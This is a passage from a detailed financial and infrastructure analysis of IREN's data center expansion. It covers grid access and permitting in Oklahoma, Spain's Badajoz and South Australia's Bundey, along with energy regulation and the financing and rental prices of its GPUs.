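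In SPP, a utility has to show that it has enough generating capacity for its customers' peak demand plus a reserve, which is 16% in summer and rises to 36% for the winter of 2026–27. If Kiowa ran at 1.6 GW and these requirements stayed the same, its utility would need almost 1.9 GW of dependable capacity for the site in summer and about 2.2 GW in winter. The utility can build power plants or buy capacity from others, but new gas plants are hard to finish by 2028 because manufacturers of large turbines have years of orders to fill. IREN could start in 2028 if the utility has spare capacity, but the full 1.6 GW would probably have to wait for new plants.

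| | Sweetwater | Kiowa |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 2,000 MW | 1,600 MW |
| Grid operator | ERCOT | SPP |
| First power | Spring 2026 at Sweetwater 1, late 2027 expected at Sweetwater 2 | Expected from 2028 |
| Data centers | 300 MW due in the last quarter of 2027 | No delivery date known |
| Position in the grid study | Conditional Base Load | Not public |
| Who risks money on new power plants | Mostly private investors | Mostly the utility and its customers |

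The Oklahoma system gives existing customers more reason to resist. When a regulated utility builds a power plant for a data center, it normally asks the state to let it recover the cost through its rates. Unless the data center has a contract that covers the plant's cost over its whole life, households could end up paying the rest. Regulators can prevent this by requiring long contracts and high minimum payments, which would make it expensive for IREN to reserve 1.6 GW.

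IREN has a better chance of connecting early in Texas, but the state can change the terms quickly, as Abbott did in August. A utility contract in Oklahoma may take longer to obtain but give more certainty about price and supply. Sweetwater is still well ahead of Kiowa because it has an energized substation, a known place in the study and halls under construction. IREN has disclosed little about Kiowa beyond the land, the planned capacity and a starting year.

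## Spain: buying a developer to obtain 490 MW of grid access

IREN entered Europe by buying a company that already had grid access there. On 7 May 2026, the day it announced the Nvidia agreement, IREN agreed to acquire Ingenostrum, S.L., a Spanish data center developer that trades as Nostrum Group (IREN, 2026). When the purchase closed on 15 June, IREN (2026) said it had gained about 490 MW of "secured, grid-connected power", more than 50 staff and a set of earlier-stage projects, which it had put at more than 1 GW in its May results. The 490 MW is about a tenth of the 5 GW pipeline.

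Neither announcement gave a price, but Simply Wall St, a share-data service, puts it at about €165 million (roughly $190 million), subject to adjustments. IREN was to pay €107.25 million in cash and €57.75 million in its own shares.

Nostrum started in 2009 as a renewable energy developer. It turned to data centers after the private equity firm Andera Partners invested in 2023, according to Capital Riesgo's *Montero Aramburu & Gómez-Villares Atencia has advised Andera Partners and Nostrum Group*. IREN has since put its own managers above the Spanish team. Ángel Corcóstegui, a former chief executive of Banco Santander, chairs the new IREN Europe, and Roberto Purcaro runs it, according to El Español's *La plataforma de AI Cloud IREN nombra a Ángel Corcóstegui presidente* (2026).

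### The sites behind the 490 MW

IREN has not said how the 490 MW is split among sites. BeBeez, a financial news site, and *Nostrum Acquired by Iren in Completed Deal* (Oladimeji, 2026) list the same six projects and sizes, which add up to 517 MW. The last column is an estimate.

| Site | Region | Reported size | Probable grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badajoz | Extremadura | 214 MW | 300 MW |
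| Cáceres | Extremadura | 214 MW | 300 MW |
| Guadalajara | Castile-La Mancha | 29 MW | 40 MW |
| Pinto | Madrid | 21 MW | 30 MW |
| Zamudio | Basque Country | 21 MW | 30 MW |
| Galicia site | Galicia | 18 MW | 25 MW |

The reported sizes are probably IT megawatts. Each is a round number divided by 1.4, and for Badajoz that number is the 300 MW in the official papers. If so, the six sites would need 725 MW from the grid, and IREN has secured about two-thirds of that.

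The 490 MW could consist of 300 MW at Badajoz, 150 MW at Cáceres and 40 MW at one of the smaller sites. The 150 MW would match CC Green, an earlier Nostrum project in Extremadura mentioned in Converge Digest's *IREN Expands into Europe with Nostrum Group Acquisition*. This split is only a guess, but it would put more than 90% of the secured power at Badajoz and Cáceres.

Oladimeji reports that the Galician site is already partly live, at 8.5 MW, and could grow to 40 MW. IREN did not mention an operating data center when it announced or completed the purchase.

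### Badajoz: what Nostrum planned and what exists

Badajoz is a city near the Portuguese border. The campus, which Nostrum called Nostrum Evergreen, is planned for an industrial park on its outskirts, and the developer is a Nostrum subsidiary named Data Riocaya. Its public record runs as follows:

- In May 2025, Nostrum announced a 300 MW data center, according to Data Center Map. On 29 May, Data Riocaya asked the regional government for priority status.
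- On 11 November 2025, the regional government granted it.
- On 23 December 2025, Data Riocaya applied for permission to build the site's high-voltage equipment. The region gave its first approval on 26 August 2026.
- In June 2026, the region opened the environmental application to public comment.
- On 21 October 2026, Economía Digital's *El gigante australiano IREN obtiene la licencia para levantar un centro* (2026) reported that IREN had a licence for the campus.
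- On 6 November 2026, Data Riocaya bought four plots, 198,605 square meters in all, from a company owned by the region.

Earthworks had not begun when the land was sold, according to Región Digital's *La Junta de Extremadura formaliza la venta de cuatro parcelas* (2026). IREN therefore had no data center at Badajoz in mid-November, a year and a half after Nostrum announced one.

Nostrum had planned to build in phases from 2026, according to Baxtel's *Ingenostrum*. Nostrum Group's *The new Nostrum Evergreen data and artificial intelligence center in Badajoz* (2025) reported that the regional government's spokesperson gave 2031 as the completion date. IREN now aims to start operations in 2028, according to Telecompaper's *Iren to build 300 MW data centre campus in Spain*. IREN has not said how many megawatts it expects to run that year.

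The first phase may be much smaller than 300 MW. The environmental application is for two buildings with a total demand of 170 MW, including 110 MW of critical load, according to the regional gazette (Diario Oficial de Extremadura, *Anuncio de 2 de junio de 2026*, 2026). The buildings consist of modules with 10 MW of IT load each, so the application covers 11 modules. To use the full 300 MW, IREN would probably need a larger design and a new or amended environmental permit.

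The same document describes 67 emergency diesel generators with about 2 million liters of fuel storage. It also lists liquid and air cooling equipment, in quantities that would suit only one module. If the list describes one module, liquid cooling could remove just over three-quarters of the heat, which suits the dense racks IREN uses for Microsoft.

The gazette notice gives no figure for water use. The planned chillers and dry coolers release heat without evaporating water, and the coolant recirculates, as it does at Childress. Day-to-day water use should therefore be low for a site of this size. But this kind of cooling needs more electricity in hot weather, and summer temperatures in Badajoz often exceed 40°C.

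A link substation would step power from the 400-kilovolt transmission grid down to 220 kilovolts, and two underground lines of about 3.3 kilometers would carry it to a second substation at the data center. In August the region gave preliminary authorization for the 220-kilovolt equipment and the site substation, according to Diario Oficial de Extremadura's *Resolución de 26 de agosto de 2026* (2026). The national government has to authorize the rest of the link substation and the lines that join it to the transmission grid. Spanish law requires a separate authorization before construction can begin, and the works may also need municipal permits.

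The region's rules also prohibit carrying out the project before the authorities issue their environmental report, and they require the environmental permit to come before planning licences. The October licence therefore suggests that either IREN had the environmental permit by then or the licence covers only preparatory work. Telecompaper describes it as a licence for civil works.

### How a large user gets power from the Spanish grid

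Red Eléctrica owns and runs Spain's transmission grid. A developer who wants hundreds of megawatts applies to it for two permits, usually together. The access permit gives the right to draw a stated number of megawatts at a particular node (a substation where lines meet). The connection permit specifies how the site will connect and what the developer must pay for. Royal Decree 1183/2020 sets out the procedure.

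The developer has to deposit a guarantee before applying. A reform in December 2023 extended this requirement to large electricity users and set the guarantee at €40 per kilowatt, or €12 million for 300 MW. Per megawatt, that is close to the default security in Texas's Batch Zero. The developer gets the guarantee back if it goes ahead with the project, and can lose it if the permits expire.

Red Eléctrica normally handles requests in the order they arrive. It checks whether the node can supply the new site on top of existing users and permit holders, including developers who have built nothing. Suppose a node can supply 500 MW, existing factories use 150 MW and a data center developer has a permit for 300 MW. A second developer who asks for 100 MW will get at most 50 MW, even though 350 MW is unused. Once that 50 MW is taken, a newcomer has to try another node, wait for the national grid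 plan to add equipment, or hope that someone else's permit lapses.

The 2023 reform also lets the government award capacity by competition, rather than in order of application, at transmission nodes where several large users want more than is available. The government can favor projects that promise more investment or an earlier start, and a winner that breaks its promises can lose the capacity.

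Permits last five years under Spain's electricity law. By the end of that period, a large user must have a contract to draw a substantial share of the power, or the capacity becomes available to others. This deadline makes it risky to collect permits and wait for a buyer. The five years start when Red Eléctrica grants the permit, so a company that buys a developer gets only the time remaining.

On 28 April 2025, voltage on the Spanish grid rose sharply, power plants disconnected one after another, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The government issued emergency measures in June, but Congress voted them down in July. In November 2025 the government adopted some of the measures, including more supervision of voltage control, by royal decree.

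Most of the response concerned power plants, but the blackout also made the behavior of large users more important. When voltage dips briefly, a data center's backup system may switch the whole site to batteries. That sudden loss of demand, which also worries ERCOT, can then push voltage up. Planners have to consider both how much power a new site will draw and whether it can stay connected through such a dip, and they may grant less capacity if it can't.

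### What "secured" means at Badajoz

Under these rules, "secured" should mean that Nostrum's subsidiaries hold valid access and connection permits. The permits are an advantage because Red Eléctrica has to count their megawatts as taken when it considers later applicants. IREN also used the phrase "grid-connected" in June, but this can't describe a physical connection at Badajoz, because the region had not yet authorized the cables and Data Riocaya had not bought the land.

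The permits also don't include electricity. IREN has to buy that on the market or under contract, and pay charges for using the grid. IREN has warned that its secured sites may get less power than expected, or get it later, and that warning applies to Spain as well.

IREN did not give the most important detail, the permits' expiry date, in either announcement. If Nostrum already held the permits when it announced the campus in May 2025, they would expire by May 2030 unless enough of the power was under contract. A start in 2028 would leave up to two years to contract it. Completion in 2031 would be after the deadline, so IREN might have to commit to much of the 300 MW before finishing the halls, or give up some of it.

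### The proposed rule on new renewable power

In May, IREN cited Spain's "constructive regulatory and permitting environment" as one reason for buying Nostrum. In August, the national government proposed a decree with stricter conditions for data centers. Under the main one, new renewable generation would have to back 80% of a data center's consumption in every hour of operation (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, press notice, *El Gobierno plantea impulsar los centros de datos sostenibles, eficientes y soberanos*, 2026).

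Matching each hour is much harder than matching a yearly total. At full load, the 170 MW phase would need 136 MW of new renewable power every hour, day and night. A megawatt of solar panels in Extremadura produces about 5.5 megawatt-hours on an average day, so supplying the site with solar alone would take roughly 600 MW of panels, plus batteries holding about 1,900 megawatt-hours to cover 14 hours of darkness and weak sun. Winter would require more of both. Contracts with wind farms would reduce the need for batteries, since wind also blows at night.

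Zambrano (2026) argued in *Por qué el decreto del Gobierno pone en riesgo la inversión* that the requirement threatens data center projects in five places in Extremadura, including Badajoz and Cáceres. The region already exports electricity, so its politicians can fairly ask why a local user should pay for more power plants. The case for the rule is that other customers already use the output of existing solar farms. A data center that runs all night would add demand when those farms produce nothing, and gas plants would often meet that demand.

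Nostrum's design leaves some room to adapt, with space at the site substation for two more incoming lines from power plants that would supply the data center directly. Nostrum's background in renewable energy could also help, although solar panels and batteries would add to the cost and might delay the opening.

The proposal also requires the operator to be established in the EU, to keep data about the center's operation there and to guard against access by the authorities of other countries. IREN Europe may satisfy the first condition, but the last could be harder for a subsidiary of an Australian company with shares listed in New York. That condition matters commercially because Gabriel Nebreda, Nostrum's chief executive, named "sovereign AI programs" among the customers he hoped to serve.

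### Buying a developer or applying afresh

If the team and the earlier-stage projects are valued at nothing, IREN paid about €337,000 per secured megawatt. A new applicant would deposit €40,000 per megawatt and expect to get it back. IREN therefore paid a large premium for permits that Red Eléctrica issues but does not sell.

The premium is still small next to the cost of the computers. Equipment for Nvidia's contract at Childress costs about $27 million per megawatt, about 70 times what IREN paid per megawatt for grid access in Spain. If Badajoz held as much computing as the four Microsoft halls and earned the same rates, its revenue would equal the whole purchase price in about five weeks.

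The time IREN saved is harder to estimate, but two years is plausible. The regional steps on record, from the request for priority status to the preliminary approval of the electrical works, took Nostrum 15 months, and most of that time had passed when IREN arrived. A new applicant would also have to find a node with spare capacity and perhaps win a competition for it. If every node large enough for the project was full, IREN might have saved far more than two years.

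IREN also took on Nostrum's obligations and any past mistakes. It has to pay for land, meet the permits' deadlines and satisfy the conditions in each approval. In August, IREN listed possible litigation and unexpected liabilities connected with Nostrum among its risks, but described no particular case.

To get priority status from Extremadura, Data Riocaya projected an investment of €1.913 billion and 330 full-time jobs. Diario Oficial de Extremadura's *Decreto 151/2025, de 11 de noviembre* (2025) binds the company only to invest more than €6 million and create more than 15 jobs in the first year of operation. In return, the region halves most of its deadlines and can compel landowners to make way for the cables. It can withdraw the status if the company neglects necessary paperwork for more than three months.

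### Support, objections and customers

Officials in Extremadura have backed the project at each stage. In September 2025, Badajoz city council told the region that it had no objection to giving the project priority status. Región Digital's *El Centro de datos de Iren será "gran proyecto tractor" para Badajoz* (2026) reported that Ignacio Gragera, speaking for the council in October 2026, called the data center a major project that would drive the local economy. The regional branch of the conservative People's Party, which governs Extremadura, warned that limits on data centers could cost the region millions in investment, according to Región Digital's *PP* (2026).

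These supporters can point to a large investment, but it comes with few jobs for its size. By Nostrum's own figures, the spending is €5.8 million for each of the 330 jobs. The regional government also has an interest as the seller of the land, and its departments decide on several of the permits.

Nobody objected when the region consulted the public on the 220-kilovolt works in spring 2026. This is weak evidence of local consent, because the consultation covered only cables and substations in and around an industrial park. Residents worried about noise, diesel fumes or water had more reason to respond to the environmental application, which was open for comment until late July. Elsewhere in Spain, campaigners have opposed data centers mainly over water, an objection that would be weaker here because of the planned cooling system.

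IREN did not link any customer to Spain in its August results, saying only that it was discussing its 2028 capacity with customers and lenders. It will need both, because Nostrum's €1.9 billion budget, about €6.4 million per megawatt, is enough for buildings and electrical equipment but not for GPUs. At 300 MW, Badajoz could hold about as much computing as the Microsoft halls, where the equipment alone costs $5.8 billion.

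## Australia: an 800 MW campus planned at Bundey, South Australia

IREN's founders come from Sydney, but the company did not announce a data center in Australia until June 2026. It plans an 800 MW campus in South Australia and has signed its own agreement to connect to the grid at a new substation northeast of Adelaide. In Spain, by contrast, it bought a developer that already held grid permits. The South Australian campus could use more than half as much electricity as the whole state now takes from the grid, and Australian ministers and regulators are still deciding what to require of a user that size.

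### From "advancing" to a signed agreement

On 7 May 2026, IREN reported only that development projects in Australia were "advancing toward connection agreement". It listed them under its 5 GW of secured power, but its other sites already add up to 5 GW, so that figure appears to exclude Bundey. That month, Daniel Roberts called Australia a "fantastic frontier", according to Barchart's *IREN Q3 earnings call highlights*. He said it was similar to Texas in its power market, land, transmission and renewables, but that Texas had been easier to do business in.

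On 3 June, IREN (2026) announced that it had signed a transmission connection agreement for Bundey. Capital Brief's *How IREN found a home for its latest data centre* reports that IREN had by then been advertising on Adelaide's trams for at least a couple of months. Allens (2026), the law firm that advised on the agreement, calls the site IREN's first Australian campus.

| Item | What is public |
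|---|---|
| Network owner | ElectraNet, which owns the state's high-voltage grid |
| Site | 1,300 acres, about 125 km northeast of Adelaide |
| Connection | Four 330-kilovolt feeder exits at the Bundey substation |
| First power | From 2028 |
| Phases | None announced by IREN; Baxtel lists expansions through 2033 |
| Planning approval | Still needed in June 2026 |
| Customer, cost, electricity supplier | Not disclosed |

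A feeder exit is the switchgear through which a line leaves a substation. If the four feeders shared 800 MW equally, each would carry 200 MW, or 267 MW with one out of service. A line at this voltage can normally carry more than that, so the campus could probably run at full power on three.

IREN expects the connection to support 800 MW "without requiring network upgrades", which would remove one of the main causes of delay at other sites. But the agreement has conditions that IREN had not yet met in June and has not listed. The company planned to start early works and order equipment while meeting them. Capital Brief instead reports that land work and procurement will begin after approval, which would leave less time before 2028.

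Crown sponsorship, a South Australian planning route, could speed up approval. Under it, a state agency backs a private project as essential infrastructure, and the planning minister decides on it instead of the local council. The Department of State Development's *Data centre crown sponsorship form* asks applicants to show that they can pay for a project and deliver it. IREN does not appear to have said whether it has applied.

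In late August, IREN reported that development at Bundey was "progressing", without giving a construction date. On its *Bundey Data Center* web page, IREN says the campus "is connected" to the state's grid but also labels it "Planned 2028". As at Badajoz, the grid connection has been agreed but not built.

### Why a data center would go to Bundey

Bundey is the South Australian end of Project EnergyConnect, a new line of about 900 km to Wagga Wagga in New South Wales, with a branch into Victoria. The line completes the country's first transmission loop between three states. The loop was operating by early October and should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, according to *Australia's first transmission loop between three states* (Vorrath, 2026).

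A site at the end of the EnergyConnect line gives a large user access to a new high-voltage substation and to generators in other states as well as those nearby. The line is designed to carry about 800 MW, which happens to match the size of the campus, but IREN can't count on all of that because the rest of the state will use the line too, often at the same times.

ElectraNet also proposes to build more lines from Bundey. Its Northern Transmission Project would connect renewable energy zones and supply future industry, according to W.Media's *IREN targets Bundey transmission hub for 800MW Australian data centre campus* (2026). The new lines could make it easier to supply the campus, although ElectraNet did not design the project for data centers.

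IREN's second Australian proposal is near the other end of EnergyConnect. Baxtel reports that in October 2026 the company showed residents early plans for Redbank, a 900 MW campus near Wagga Wagga, but had not yet secured power for it. IREN seems to be looking for places with new transmission capacity that other large users have not yet claimed, much as it once looked for spare hydroelectric power in British Columbia.

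Distance from customers matters less. IREN says undersea cables link the site with Singapore, Indonesia, South Korea and Japan. Light would take about 55 milliseconds to make a round trip through fiber between Adelaide and Singapore on the most direct route, and real cable routes are longer. Even a delay of a tenth of a second is hard to notice when a chatbot takes several seconds to finish an answer, and it makes almost no difference to training.

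### 800 MW on a small grid

South Australia has used roughly 12 terawatt-hours (TWh) of grid electricity a year in recent years, an average of about 1,370 MW, according to the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid and wholesale market shared by the eastern and southern states. The record peak, in January 2011, was about 3,400 MW.

- At full power all year, the campus would use 800 MW × 8,760 hours, or 7.0 TWh.
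- That is 58% of the state's average demand and 24% of its record peak.
- If the campus averaged 80% of its limit, it would use 5.6 TWh, or 47% of average demand.

The campus would also be large for the country. Australian data centers used about 3.9 TWh in the year to June 2025, and AEMO projects 12.0 TWh by the year to June 2030, according to Arche Energy's *New connection rules are making BESS a necessity for data centres* (2026). At full power, Bundey would account for almost all of that growth, though it is unlikely to reach that level by 2030. *Getting the balance right*, a report from the government's green investment bank, CEFC, projects 2.2 to 3.2 GW of data centers nationwide by 2035, of which Bundey would be a quarter to a third.

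South Australia gets more than 70% of its electricity from wind and sun. It aims for 100% "net" renewable energy by 2027, meaning that over a year it would produce as much renewable electricity as it uses. It would still burn gas or import power on calm nights, and export surplus power when it is windy or sunny. A load as large as Bundey would upset this balance unless someone built more wind and solar farms to match.

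Wind farms in the state produce about 35% of their maximum output on average, so matching 800 MW of constant demand over a year would take about 2,300 MW of new wind capacity. But on a calm evening those wind farms might produce a tenth of their maximum, or 230 MW, leaving the campus 570 MW short. Batteries holding 2,850 MWh could cover that shortfall for five hours. Covering it for two days would take more than 27,000 MWh, and gas plants or imports are usually cheaper for a lull that long.

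The region already has a smaller arrangement of this kind. Neoen, a renewable energy company, agreed to supply BHP's Olympic Dam mine with 70 MW around the clock, using a large battery and a wind farm in the same council area as Bundey. IREN would need more than 11 contracts of that size.

The campus would help the grid at some hours. On mild, sunny days, rooftop panels can meet the whole state's demand around midday, and AEMO then struggles to keep the grid stable because so few power plants are running. A steady 800 MW load would absorb some of the surplus that solar and wind farms now waste.

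Unlike a Bitcoin mine, an AI campus has to run in the evening, when power can be very expensive. The market's price cap is above A$20,000 per megawatt-hour, so without contracts to fix its costs, a campus drawing 800 MW could pay more than A$16 million for an hour at the cap. IREN has not disclosed any supply contract for Bundey.

### Five sets of rules

Australia's market resembles the one in Texas, as Roberts noted, so a data center doesn't normally have to add new generation. Several proposals in 2026 would change that. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which writes the market's rules, has to turn most of them into law.

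| Proposal | Step reached | What it would mean for an 800 MW campus |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Draft in March 2026, final rule due in late October | Stay connected through voltage dips and limit swings in demand |
| Live monitoring | AEMO's request in July | Let AEMO see its demand in real time |
| Network costs | Two ministerial requests in August | Pay for grid upgrades that it causes or brings forward |
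| Renewable offset | Energy ministers' agreement in July | Invest in new renewable power and backup to match its use |
| Firm power | Proposal reported in October | Have enough firm power or risk an order to power down |

The technical standards address the risk of large loads disconnecting from the grid all at once, which also worries grid operators in Texas and Spain. In July 2024, 60 data centers in Virginia simultaneously stopped drawing 1,500 MW during a single fault, according to AEMC (2026). If Bundey switched to its batteries in the same way, South Australia could suddenly lose 800 MW of demand. The surplus power would flow to other states over lines that might already be full.

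The draft applies to centers of 30 MW or more and also limits how much they can change their power use, Renew Economy reports. That limit matters for AI training because thousands of GPUs compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, making the site's demand rise and fall sharply. Batteries on site can smooth these swings. The rule would not be retrospective, so IREN may be exempt because it signed its agreement in June. That depends on whether the final rule exempts signed projects or only finished ones.

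AEMO also wants binding rules for operating large data centers, according to W.Media's *AEMO seeks new electricity rules for AI-era data centres in Australia* (2026). AEMO's *Operational integration and visibility of large inverter based loads* (2026) covers hydrogen plants and battery charging hubs as well. These rules should be among the cheapest requirements for Bundey to meet, since they mainly concern data and coordination.

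Chris Bowen, the federal energy minister, has proposed rules to keep existing customers from paying for lines that data centers cause or accelerate. The law firm Mallesons, in *Who pays for the grid?*, lists seven gaps in the present rules that Bowen wants to close, and expects the last three to take longer because they are more complex. IREN says Bundey needs no upgrades, so the company might owe little. But it could owe more if the campus leads ElectraNet to build the Northern Transmission Project earlier.

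### Renewable power now or later

The renewable offset would probably cost IREN more than the other rules. On 8 May 2026, Australia's energy ministers asked the AEMC how to make data centers fully offset their electricity demand. According to AEMC (2026), the ministers wanted data centers to invest in additional renewable generation in their own state or territory and to have enough backup ("firming") for hours without wind or sun. They also wanted data centers to choose efficient locations and be flexible about when they use power.

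In July the ministers agreed to make offsets mandatory, with Queensland and the Northern Territory dissenting, according to Greatest Good's *Three major data centre reforms announced* (2026). They planned to consider the rule changes in September. The obligation would use certificates called Renewable Electricity Guarantees of Origin, each representing one megawatt-hour of renewable power. At full power, Bundey would need about 7 million a year.

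Once ministers settle the design, the certificate obligation will take about 12 months to implement and the changes to connections and registration will take 24 to 36 months, according to Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026). If that happens at the end of 2026, the obligation could start around the end of 2027 and the connection changes between late 2028 and late 2029. Bundey's first halls could therefore open under the new certificate rule but the old connection rules.

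IREN could probably afford the wind farms. At recent Australian construction costs of roughly A$3.3 million per megawatt, 2,300 MW would cost about A$7.6 billion, or around US$5 billion. By comparison, the computers for 800 MW would cost about US$21 billion at the price IREN is paying to equip 60 MW for Nvidia. IREN wouldn't have to build the wind farms itself, since a long contract to buy their output can help a developer borrow the money to build them.

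Timing is a harder problem, because a data center can be ready in two years, while a large wind farm often takes five or more from planning to full output. If data centers had to wait for their own renewable supply, Bundey could open in 2028 only if IREN secured projects that were already well advanced. *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later* (Williamson, 2026) reports that the AEMC suggested letting data centers build now and add renewables later. It also reports an estimate that this could add A$40 billion to power bills, and an argument that data centers should pay the extra cost.

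Bills could rise because the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the wholesale price for every buyer. If a new data center starts using power before new wind farms add supply, more expensive gas plants run more often, and households pay the higher price too. How much A$40 billion would add to bills depends on the period it is spread over. Over ten years, it would add about A$22 to each megawatt-hour if spread evenly across the roughly 180 TWh that the eastern and southern states use each year. A household that uses 5.8 megawatt-hours a year would pay about A$130 more annually.

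Such an estimate depends on how many of the proposed data centers open, how late their renewable supply arrives and what gas costs in the meantime. Even if few open, a single 800 MW campus could have a large effect within South Australia, especially on evenings when the power lines from other states are full.

As a compromise between waiting and building freely, a data center could open early but pay for the higher electricity prices it causes until its wind farms are ready. That would give IREN a reason to sign renewable contracts quickly without delaying the first halls, although regulators would have to estimate what prices would have been without the campus.

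### Firm power and the threat of a shutdown

In late October, Hannam (2026) reported in *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off* on another proposal from Bowen, under which data centers without enough firm power could have to power down to help keep the grid stable. Firm power is supply that a user can count on in any weather, such as a gas plant, a charged battery or a contract backed by one of them.

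The proposal would address a weakness in annual offsets. A campus could buy 7 million certificates from wind and solar farms and still draw 800 MW from gas plants on a calm winter night. A firm power rule would shift the risk of shortage to the data center, which would either pay for backup or lose power before households did.

The cost of this to IREN will depend on what counts as firm. A contract with an existing gas plant might be fairly cheap but would add no new capacity. New batteries would add capacity, but only for a few hours at a time. On-site diesel generators would keep the computers running if the campus were ordered off the grid. At the ratio planned for Badajoz, 67 generators for 170 MW, Bundey would need about 315. If regulators limited the generators' running hours to control pollution, IREN would still need another power source for a long shortage.

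In October 2026, Quantum DC proposed a rival 1.2 GW data center and energy hub at Tungkillo, 55 km east of Adelaide. It takes a different approach to power, with plans to install gas turbines on site. The company aims to open the first stage in 2028 but still needs local approval, according to ServerNews' *Quantum DC намерена построить кампус ЦОД мощностью 1,2 ГВт* (2026) and Baxtel. The turbines would provide firm power and reduce its reliance on the grid, but they would not satisfy a requirement for new renewable supply.

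### Support and doubts in South Australia

The state's premier, Peter Malinauskas, endorsed the Bundey campus in IREN's own announcement. Malinauskas, who has appointed a minister for artificial intelligence, expects the project to bring hundreds of construction jobs and stronger renewable energy infrastructure. IREN forecasts more than 500 jobs during construction and over 200 afterwards. The latter figure works out to about one permanent job for every 4 MW, a far lower ratio than Nostrum projected at Badajoz.

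Capital Brief describes the local mayor as ecstatic. Bundey has no official residents, so few people live close enough to object to noise or new buildings. No organized campaign against the campus appears to be on record. Water could still become an issue because the area is so dry, and IREN has not said how much water the campus would use or where it would come from. A cooling system that recirculates its water, like the one at Childress, would keep the amount low.

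The main objections are to data centers in general. AEMC chair Anna Collyer said Australia can't pursue the opportunity "at the expense of energy customers" (W.Media, *AEMC advances data centre grid rules*). Much like critics of Sweetwater, Renew Economy warns that households will pay for network equipment built for a developer that goes bust. That risk is smaller at Bundey if IREN is right that the substation can already supply the campus.

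David Stevenson, chief executive of the Regional Council of Goyder, expects the project to create significant employment if it goes ahead. He told Tiller, in *Major AI Development Proposed for South Australia’s Mid North*, that the council had received only a "very high-level briefing" earlier in 2026, while IREN was still looking into electricity and other services. Stevenson said that the state government and IREN both seemed confident, but that the likelihood of the campus being built was "yet to crystallise".

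## How the conversion is paid for

Grid access is one of IREN's smaller costs. In the year to June 2026, the company spent $4.3 billion on buildings, electrical equipment and computers, while its AI cloud business brought in $129 million of revenue. It spent about $5 billion in the next quarter. Most of the money came from customer prepayments, borrowing and sales of new shares.

### Paying for one batch of GPUs

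IREN typically buys GPUs through a subsidiary, for a particular customer or site. The customer pays part of its rent in advance, a lender provides most of the rest, and IREN covers any remainder with its own cash.

A prepayment brings cash in earlier without adding to revenue. If a customer agrees to pay $100 million a year for five years and prepays $100 million, IREN still earns $500 million but receives only $400 million of it after the GPUs start. At the end of June, IREN held $1.8 billion of prepayments, nearly all for service more than a year away. Microsoft had therefore probably paid most of its $1.9 billion prepayment before the first hall opened, so the late halls are delaying little of that cash.

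The GPUs and the customer's rent secure the loan. The rent matters more, because GPUs lose value quickly once faster ones go on sale. The lender releases the money in stages as equipment arrives, so IREN doesn't pay interest on GPUs it hasn't received.

IREN's two largest GPU loans show how much the terms can vary. The GPU costs and yearly interest below are calculated from IREN's figures.

| | Microsoft halls, Childress | Mackenzie |
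|---|---|---|
| Cost of GPUs and related equipment | About $5.8bn | About $2.7bn |
| Loan | $3.6bn | $2.4bn |
| Loan as a share of that cost | 62% | 90% |
| Customer prepayment | $1.9bn | Not disclosed |
| Interest rate | 6.0% on average, before fees | 9.0%, fixed |
| Interest in a full year, if fully drawn | $216m | $216m |
| Repayment due | By the end of 2031 | Two and a half years after funding |

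For the Microsoft halls, the loan and the prepayments together cover 96% of the GPU cost. IREN must fund the remaining $230 million or so, plus the whole cost of the buildings. The terms changed little after February, when managers expected a rate just below 6% and coverage of about 95%, according to MarketBeat.

At Mackenzie, the loan alone covers 90% of the cost of the GPUs. IREN says customer prepayments bring total funding above that cost, and that it can spend the surplus on data centers. IREN may therefore have put none of its own cash into those GPUs.

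### Why Mackenzie's loan costs more

IREN pays as much interest on the Mackenzie loan as on a Microsoft loan one and a half times the size. The main reason is that the Mackenzie loan depends on payments from less creditworthy customers. Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, AAA, so lenders relying on its payments run little risk of missed payments. IREN describes the customers behind the Mackenzie loan as below investment grade, meaning rating agencies would see a substantial risk of default. The extra three percentage points of interest on the Mackenzie loan would compensate a lender for, say, a 6% chance each year of losing half its money.

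The customers' credit explains only part of the gap. Mackenzie's lenders are also financing a much larger share of the equipment, so a fall in GPU prices would hurt them sooner. 金融界's *Blue Owl(OWL.US)联手PIMCO，为IREN(IREN.US)量身定制24亿美元GPU融资* (2026) reports that Kurt Tenenbaum of Blue Owl, the investment firm that led the financing, said the deal combined equipment finance with direct lending to IREN, so the rate probably also reflects IREN's own credit.

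The loan's short repayment period puts pressure on IREN to earn the money back quickly. Repaying $2.4 billion in equal quarterly installments over two and a half years would take about $1.1 billion a year, including interest. If IREN recovered the cost of the GPUs in two years, it would earn $1.3 billion a year from them after running costs, enough to cover the payments. If recovery took three years, it would earn $0.9 billion a year and have to refinance part of the loan or use other cash. Customers who have prepaid also pay IREN less while the loan is outstanding.

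### What a megawatt rents for

IREN's contract prices have more than doubled in a year. The later prices come from 金融界's account of the November 2026 results call.

| Contract | Length | Revenue per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 2025 | 5 years | $9.7m (IT) |
| Nvidia, May 2026 | 5 years | $11.3m (probably gross) |
| Signed July to September 2026 | 5 years | About $17m (IT) |
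| Signed July to September 2026 | 3 years | $19m to $23m (IT) |
| Signed after September 2026 | 5 years | $22m (IT) |
| Signed after September 2026 | Short | More than $40m (IT) |

If air-cooled halls need 1.2 to 1.5 gross megawatts for each IT megawatt, Nvidia's price comes to about $14 million to $17 million per IT megawatt.

The contracts also cover different things. Microsoft rents dedicated GB300s and probably brings most of its own software, while Nvidia's price includes managed services. IREN has not said which GPUs or services the newest contracts include. If each GPU used as much power as in the Microsoft halls, $22 million per megawatt would be about $6.60 per GPU-hour, compared with Microsoft's $2.91.

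Some of the increase covers higher costs. Anthony Lewis, IREN's chief financial officer, said shortages of memory and storage were pushing up GPU prices, and IREN passed the increases on to new customers. IREN is also using Nvidia software that lets it install more GPUs on the same power supply and slows them down in the rare moments when they would otherwise draw too much power. That raises revenue per megawatt even if the hourly price of renting a GPU stays the same, but IREN has to buy the extra GPUs.

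The older H100s are better evidence that demand has pushed prices up. IREN had already bought these chips when it signed new multi-year contracts for them at twice the earlier price. But they are a small part of its fleet, so their prices are weak evidence of what tens of thousands of newer GPUs will earn in a few years.

### Testing the two-year payback

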